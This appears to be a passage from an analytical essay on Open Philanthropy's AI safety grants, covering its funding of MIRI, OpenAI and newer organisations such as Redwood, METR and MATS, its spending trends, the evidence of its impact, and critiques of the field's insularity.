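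Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in depth after about two years. Instead, it changed how it set the size of its grants. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*, Karnofsky announced an experiment in which a committee would set the size of grants to some of the largest grantees in the effective altruism community by combining its members' judgements. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records a grant of $2,652,500 over two years set by this method. In 2020 the committee settled on another $7,703,750, more than 15 times the 2016 sum. Open Philanthropy published no new appraisal of the research with the 2020 grant and wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before.

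MIRI (2020) calculated that this money, together with the rest of the 2019 grant, would cover roughly 60% of its budget for two years, which was above the limit Karnofsky had described in 2018. Of this money, $1.46 million came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who had begun giving through Open Philanthropy. Without his share, the proportion falls to about half. Open Philanthropy's own funding may therefore have stayed within the limit, but MIRI still depended on its recommendation for the full 60%.

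At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the main research it had begun in 2017 had made too little progress, and started to wind it down. In 2024 it made public communication and policy its priorities, and it has since argued for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. Open Philanthropy's four general support grants to MIRI totalled about $14.6 million. The advisors who were sceptical in 2016 look largely right about the research, but the grants also kept MIRI going, and its later public campaign may prove more important.

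### OpenAI and the board seat

Open Philanthropy (2017) explained why it was giving OpenAI, then a non-profit, $10 million a year for three years. The $30 million grant made up about three quarters of Open Philanthropy's AI giving that year. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance.

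Open Philanthropy openly made its grant to OpenAI to gain influence there. The money was general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, but the case for the grant depended on what the partnership would bring. Karnofsky expected to visit about once a week. He planned to encourage alignment research wherever there was promising work to do, along with intensive study of future policy problems and good basic research.

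The grant to OpenAI responded to a weakness in the university programme. Karnofsky told a GiveWell audience in New York that perhaps half or more of the exciting work in AI was now happening in industry, which also had the good jobs (GiveWell, 2017). Open Philanthropy could not reasonably pay Google to work on safety, but it could give to OpenAI. He wanted to change the culture there so that safety became as interesting and prestigious as the problems AI researchers already worked on.

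Open Philanthropy also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important and far more influential than groups that worked only on reducing risk. A close relationship with such a company would help in many possible futures, while a particular line of research might help in only one. Because OpenAI had plenty of other money, a $30 million grant would not make it too dependent.

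The conflicts of interest were serious. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy, and both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed this with the grant, but it had relied heavily on its technical advisors in judging that OpenAI and DeepMind were the two companies most worth building relationships with. In the MIRI review, staff had avoided papers that Christiano might have worked on. The OpenAI grant was 60 times as large, and Open Philanthropy described conversations with other laboratories and safety groups, but no comparable step to limit the role of the advisors with conflicts. From August 2017 it generally no longer published such disclosures, and it removed most of the old ones from its website.

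### Did the money speed up AI?

Critics object that Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, whose main business was making AI more capable. If AI is dangerous and the world needs time to prepare, they argue, the grant may have done more harm than all the safety research did good. This risk was foreseeable in 2017, when Open Philanthropy wrote that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art. Open Philanthropy had listed its reservations about MIRI at length, but in its published case for the OpenAI grant it did not discuss whether the money might speed up AI development.

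Karnofsky answered the objection on the Dwarkesh Podcast in January 2023. He agreed that faster progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force overall. He thought it had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He added that the grant was a separate matter from OpenAI's overall record, since Open Philanthropy had made it largely to take part in the company's early decisions.

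How much the grant sped up OpenAI's work depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. OpenAI had already been running for more than a year and had other wealthy backers. Defenders of the grant argue that OpenAI would have raised money elsewhere, or a little sooner. Critics reply that frontier research is risky, and that a laboratory with more money can try more experiments before it has to impress the next investor. The defenders are probably right about this, given how many people wanted to fund OpenAI.

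The case for the grant therefore depends almost entirely on the board seat, and public evidence of the seat's effect is poor. Karnofsky said on the podcast that taking part had been beneficial, but he did not name a decision he had changed. Board discussions are usually confidential, and even someone present might struggle to say what would have happened without one member. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask after three years whether its involvement was "tangibly helping" OpenAI become a force for safety, but outsiders still cannot answer that question with any confidence.

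Karnofsky later said in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023) that a careful AI company could pay for a lot of safety research and influence regulation, but could also leave everyone less time to work out what was going on.

### New organisations from 2018

MIRI and OpenAI existed before Open Philanthropy had an AI programme, but several of its later grantees were new, and it was often among their earliest large funders. These are some of its main grants to six of them.

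| Recipient | Date and sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Ought | May 2018, $525,000; November 2019, $1 million; 2020, $1,593,333 | General support |
| Redwood Research | November 2021, $9.42 million; 2022, $10.7 million | General support |
| Alignment Research Center | March 2022, $265,000 | General support |
| Center for AI Safety | November 2022, $5.16 million; April 2023, $4.0 million | General support |
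| FAR AI | July 2023, $460,000 | General support |
| MATS | November 2022, $1,538,000; April 2023, $245,000 | Training programme, paid through other organisations |

Ought studied factored cognition, which means splitting a hard question into small parts that people or machines can answer separately. If this worked, people might be able to check the reasoning of a system too complicated for them to judge as a whole. Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)* shows that the committee that set MIRI's grant amounts also set the size of Ought's 2020 grant. Ought gradually put more of its effort into Elicit, a research assistant built on language models, and made it a separate company in 2023. By 2026 the grants had therefore resulted in a useful product and a business, but not the alignment research organisation Open Philanthropy had set out to support.

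Redwood Research began by training language models to avoid one kind of bad output very reliably and studying what happens inside neural networks. Its first two large grants totalled about $20 million in roughly a year, slightly more than all of CHAI's grants combined. Redwood later moved to what it calls AI control, designing safeguards that should hold even if a model tries to get around them. It was still doing this in 2026, and control has become an established line of safety research.

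Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021 to work on the theory of alignment. Open Philanthropy gave the center a small first grant, so it was again funding one of its own advisors. The center also set up a team to test whether AI models had dangerous abilities. In 2023 that team became an independent organisation, METR, while the center continued its theoretical work. By 2026 METR was one of the best-known outside evaluators of AI models. In his 2023 interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky said it would have been much better if everyone had been talking about tests for dangerous abilities five years earlier, but acknowledged that the research might have been too hard before the models got good.

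The Center for AI Safety does technical research and tries to bring more people into the field. In 2023 it organised a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and many leading AI scientists and company heads signed it. FAR AI looks for weaknesses in AI systems, and its researchers helped show that amateurs could beat a superhuman Go program by exploiting a blind spot. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. All three were still operating in 2026, and MATS had become an important route into jobs at the other organisations.

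Karnofsky was still handling the larger grants when Open Philanthropy funded Redwood, but Cotra was mainly responsible for those from April 2023 onwards. There were also more funders in the field by then. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, supported Redwood, FAR AI and the evaluation team that became METR. Having a second funder gave these groups some of the outside judgement that MIRI had lacked, though the two funders belonged to much the same community.

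### Hits, misses and changes of course

Karnofsky told the New York audience that with hits-based giving, nine out of ten big bets might fail "miserably and even comically". At another event, in San Francisco, he said that about half of a programme officer's spending should go to grants that he and Tuna found persuasive (GiveWell, 2017). Another 40% could go to grants they could imagine finding persuasive if they knew more, and the last 10% to grants that made no sense to them.

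Far fewer than nine in ten of the independent organisations failed in that way. Most were still working on AI safety in 2026, but survival is a lenient measure of success for a non-profit whose main funder keeps renewing its grants. Judged by whether the original research plans succeeded, the record looks much closer to what Karnofsky predicted. MIRI wound down its newer research, Ought became a software business, and Redwood did its best-known work after changing direction.

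General support made these changes possible because grantees could drop a plan without asking Open Philanthropy's permission. It also makes the grants harder to evaluate. METR is a good candidate for a hit, but it grew out of an organisation that Christiano had founded to do theory, and other donors helped pay for it. Hits-based giving allows for this sort of luck and for almost any mixture of results, so the mixture is weak evidence that the method works.

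Karnofsky said in San Francisco that he did not know whether hits-based giving did more good than GiveWell's approach. He thought nobody could calculate its historical return because it was too hard to find all the failed attempts. Open Philanthropy could assess its own grants more easily than a historian could, because it knew every grant it had made and its staff often recorded probability forecasts before the money went out. It has never published most of those forecasts.

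## How much was spent, and what it did to the field

Open Philanthropy put technical safety, AI policy, forecasting and its grant to OpenAI under a single heading, "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Its AI totals therefore overstate its spending on technical research, in some years by a large amount.

### The yearly figures

The figures for 2016 and 2017 below come from Karnofsky's annual reviews. Those for 2022 to 2024 come from an outsider's count of the grants in Open Philanthropy's database. The count treated evaluations (tests of what AI models can do) separately.

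| Year | All AI grants | Technical safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | about $11 million | about $8.5 million for CHAI, Montreal and MIRI |
| 2017 | about $40 million | $6.5 million in three grants, plus whatever OpenAI spent on safety |
| 2022 | no comparable total | $62.1 million, without evaluations |
| 2023 | no comparable total | $43.4 million, without evaluations |
| 2024, to October | no comparable total | $28 million, about $9 million of it for work other than evaluations |

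Open Philanthropy's total for AI grants in 2016 is a fair guide to its spending on technical safety research, since most of the rest went to the Future of Humanity Institute, as Karnofsky reported. The 2017 total is a much worse guide, because OpenAI received $30 million in general support, while the three technical research grants Karnofsky listed, to MIRI and to professors at Stanford and Berkeley, made up only about 16% of the money. The largest AI grant in 2018 was for policy and launched the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, according to Karnofsky. His reviews for 2018 to 2020 gave no total for AI.

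Open Philanthropy had made $330 million in AI grants by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly chapter on the field's donors and organisations. About a quarter of the total, roughly $80 million, went to CHAI, MIRI, Redwood, the 2021 request for proposals and the PhD fellowship. The true share for technical research was higher because many smaller grants also funded it, but Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a figure.

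Timing also distorts the annual figures, because Open Philanthropy counts a grant when it recommends it, even if the grantee will spend the money over five years. Spread evenly over their terms, the three technical grants of 2017 come to only about $1.9 million a year. The renewal of CHAI's grant added more than $11 million to the 2021 figure for work that would last until 2026. The year of a grant can also be uncertain. Karnofsky included the Georgetown grant in his review of 2018, then explained in *Our Progress in 2019 and Plans for 2020* that it belonged to 2019.

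### The fall after 2022

In October 2024, an outsider published *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a count based on Open Philanthropy's grants database. The writer removed the policy grants and sorted the rest by research area, usually from a grant's title alone. Evaluations accounted for 68% of the $28 million that technical safety had received so far that year. The writer projected that all other technical work would receive $10.8 million in 2024, 83% less than in 2022, and worried that evaluations might show when dangerous systems were arriving without stopping anyone from building them.

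The October count took a few hours, and the writer expected it to contain errors. Another writer, using the same database, put all of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2023 at about $46 million. That is only slightly more than the $43.4 million the October count gave for technical work excluding evaluations, so the two writers must have defined the field quite differently.

A member of Open Philanthropy's technical grants staff agreed with most of the analysis but said that the 2024 data were incomplete. Two months of the year remained, and the website did not yet list every approved grant. The $28 million was therefore a modest underestimate and not directly comparable with earlier years. The staff member also defended evaluations, arguing that evidence of what models can do might persuade people to accept safeguards that take time and money.

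A modest underestimate cannot explain a fall of some $50 million, so new grants for other technical work clearly dropped. But 2022 was an unusual year to measure from, because Redwood's second grant, the Center for AI Safety's first and the awards from the 2021 request for proposals came to about $30 million, nearly half of that year's figure. Some of the awards paid for two years of work, so the money reaching researchers must have fallen less steeply than the totals in the database.

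Spending peaked while Karnofsky was still handling the larger grants, and most of the fall came after he went on leave in March 2023. Berger and Cotra were in charge by then, but they had inherited a shortage of grantmakers. Karnofsky had written in early 2020 that hiring would not be a major focus that year. After the departures of 2021, Bergal eventually gave up technical grants too and moved to the "capacity-building" team, which funds training, events and career advice. She thought that team was several times more impactful.

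Suitable replacements were scarce. Campos and Schiff point out that a grantmaker in this field may need advanced machine learning skills, for which AI companies pay extremely high wages. For a time, Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy whose main job was funding technical research. Favaloro then set up a second team to supplement her work, starting with junior grantmakers.

Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) acknowledged that the organisation had been slow to act as better AI models made technical safety research more valuable, and that it was now "playing catch-up". The organisation was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been making some grants in the meantime. The request for proposals that Open Philanthropy issued in 2025 covered 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki. Its expected budget of $40 million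 over five months was more than the October count had found for the first ten months of 2024. Karnofsky had left by then, so his successors were responsible for this expansion.

### Evidence of an effect

In May 2016 Karnofsky promised to formally review the AI work in about a year. In his report on 2016, he called AI a cause with a very long time horizon and said Open Philanthropy could not yet point to any tangible impact. That was reasonable, since most of the grants were only months old.

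Staff completed the internal AI review in 2017, but Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published even a summary. In his report on 2019, Karnofsky wrote that the effort to evaluate grants had produced one finished case study and several shorter pieces, which he thought unsuitable for publication because they drew on frank conversations with grantees. He had learned most from them about criminal justice and farm animal welfare, where results come sooner. A year later, he wrote in *Our Progress in 2020 and Plans for 2021* that Open Philanthropy had "temporarily deprioritized" impact evaluation and did not expect much progress in 2021. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold grantees' remarks but a weaker one for withholding the general conclusions, and without those conclusions outsiders have to rely on more selective evidence.

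Open Philanthropy was more confident in later statements. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that the organisation could now see "material signs of our impact", though he meant all its causes. For AI, Open Philanthropy pointed to Redwood's work on control, which researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute had taken up. It also mentioned Cybench, a test of AI models' hacking ability that Percy Liang created with its support and that evaluators now use before the release of new models. Liang had received his first grant in 2017 for quite different research. This fits Karnofsky's argument that the people funded would still be useful when their early results were not, although Liang was already a successful professor and might have built such a test anyway. These examples come from an appeal to other donors, in which Open Philanthropy had no reason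 to dwell on failures.

The most systematic evidence comes from two surveys that the capacity-building team ran in 2020 and 2023. Asya Bergal describes the respondents as people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI companies, staff at technical and policy organisations, and promising people early in their careers. The team asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. In 2023, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Of the 329 people in the published table, 82 named a university group, 66 named the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, and 37 named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder.

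The survey does not show that the funding brought 60% of these people into the field, because some would have entered it anyway. The team surveyed people who had already entered the field or looked likely to, so the results cannot show how many others attended the same programmes and went on to do something else. The team also had a stake in the results, because it was partly evaluating its own grants, and Bergal presents the results in a post urging more people to do this kind of work.

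The survey is even weaker evidence for the technical grants. Nine people named Redwood and six named MATS. CHAI and the PhD fellowship are not in the table, though it includes answers that only five people gave, such as *Cold Takes*, Karnofsky's blog. Academics might have answered differently, but Bergal does not mention them among the respondents. On this evidence, student groups and career advice, which were mostly the work of a different team, brought in more people than the grants to professors did.

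Bergal also quotes a recipient of one of the organisation's career grants, who thought they would probably have reached AI governance anyway, but that the grant and a fellowship had made them useful much sooner. This effect may be common and is worth having, but measuring the funder's impact by headcount would mean crediting it with the whole career.

Dewey had wanted to measure the field's progress by headcount, but the number depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 for safety and ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers. They found 9,634 authors who had written on safety and not on ethics, of whom only 1,233 had more than one paper in the collection. A rough estimate from around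 2023 put the safety teams of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a smaller company, Conjecture, at a total of 25 to 95 people. On any of these counts the field is far larger than the few small groups of 2016, but many of the people in it never received a grant from Open Philanthropy.

### What would have happened anyway

Many people became interested in AI safety soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Open Philanthropy cannot take credit for that interest, but its grants probably mattered more for the opportunities open to newcomers. MATS had places for only about 60 of its 460 applicants in the summer of 2023, and without earlier funding there might have been no programme to apply to.

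AI companies would also have done some safety research without philanthropy. Their safety teams were worth about $32 million a year by the same rough estimate (range $19 million to $54 million), not far below Open Philanthropy's technical spending in 2023. The two sums are not entirely separate, because some of the companies' researchers had come through programmes that Open Philanthropy funded.

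Other funders also became important. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $30 million to AI safety in 2023. The FTX Future Fund promised roughly the same amount between February and August 2022, but FTX then collapsed and many grantees faced having to return money. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave MIRI $15.6 million, more than Open Philanthropy's four general support grants to it combined. In April 2023 the UK government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models, and the US National Science Foundation planned a $20 million safety research programme, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy.

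Most of this money arrived in 2021 or later. The case that Open Philanthropy's grants had a counterfactual effect is therefore strongest for 2016 to 2020, when a researcher it turned down had few other sources of funding. Karnofsky was in charge throughout those years. Campos and Schiff think it "difficult to overstate" the importance of the money to the field's growth, but they are much less sure how it affected the risk from AI. An environmental funder can measure water quality, but nobody can observe whether a grant prevented a catastrophe.

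### A closed circle?

*Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), an influential criticism of the field by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four of the community's activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. According to a summary by Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed was a researcher, the paper argues that building the community and producing knowledge reinforce each other. The same group can recruit newcomers, forecast the danger, publish research about it and award prizes for the best ideas, which its members then take into companies, universities and policy organisations.

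*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) credits Ahmed and colleagues with identifying a risk of intellectual monoculture in a community that relies heavily on trust and reputation. Bergal's survey gives this criticism some support. She counts it as a success that 60% of respondents named something her team funded, but a critic could take the same figure as evidence that one funder has greatly influenced who enters the field and what they believe.

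Open Philanthropy's best reply is that it paid people to challenge its views. In 2023 it ran a contest for essays that might change its thinking on AI, and received 135 entries. Open Philanthropy says it gave a separate $75,000 prize to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a tournament about existential risk. Berger and Oehlsen say the report strongly challenged the organisation's thinking. They add that Open Philanthropy funded groups on both sides of a dispute over whether language models make biological attacks easier.

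The contest is only a partial answer. Ahmed and colleagues had included prize competitions among the practices they studied, and Open Philanthropy's staff still chose the winning arguments. One staff member expected most entries to come from people who shared the staff's basic worldview, and worried about missing a good point written in an unfamiliar style. The early university grants are a better defence, because Bengio, Liang and Levine had reputations that did not depend on effective altruism, and other machine learning researchers could judge their work.

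That defence weakened as non-profits received more of the money. Transformer describes researchers and funders who work in the same few buildings, live together and marry one another. Paul Christiano, whose organisation gave rise to METR, is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for one kind of interpretability research "misguided" and blamed it partly on grantmakers. Academics who study language complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, which counts in the article's favour. Researchers usually respond that they need to move quickly. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time in this field.

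Other critics think the field has closed itself off from people who study the harms AI already causes. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes an insular community with its own terminology and overlapping funding networks, and argues that the community's ideas shaped AI companies' safety rules without democratic deliberation. In the network of authors that Roytburg and Miller studied, 83% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

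However, the ethics researchers kept to themselves almost as much as the safety researchers did, and Open Philanthropy's money is an unlikely explanation for that. The division is real but less complete than the headline figure suggests, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had published something that touched on both subjects.

Dependence on one donor is harder to defend, and Open Philanthropy made little attempt to defend it. It admitted that it and Good Ventures provided a large share of the field's philanthropic funding, and said that others could correct its blind spots. Good Ventures also declined to fund some work that Open Philanthropy's staff considered outstanding. Open Philanthropy has since advised more than 20 other individual donors and sometimes offered to match their gifts. More donors would help only if they judged grants for themselves, and those who follow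 Open Philanthropy's advice add money but little independent judgement.

Campos and Schiff raise a related concern. Because the field's leading funders and organisations have close ties to AI companies, they may be reluctant to support anything too hostile to those companies. This is difficult to test from a list of grants, which leaves out proposals that nobody funded or thought worth submitting.

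### Too little money?

Some critics who share Open Philanthropy's view of AI think it spent too little on AI safety. Karnofsky had called the cause an outlier in importance, but by one count only about 12% of the organisation's giving had gone to it. In 2018 he decided to hold more money in reserve until he was clearer about which causes deserved it. If there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036, the critics can reasonably question why he waited. Open Philanthropy itself later argued that the field was underfunded, estimating that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to limit climate change.

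The usual reply is that there were too few good projects, which is also part of Favaloro's explanation. Spending faster might also have attracted more academics who relabelled their existing research.

This is a fairly good answer for the early years, because few people in the field could supervise anyone. It is less convincing for 2023 and 2024, when there were many more researchers, and a funder that had set out to create good projects could not just wait for them to appear.
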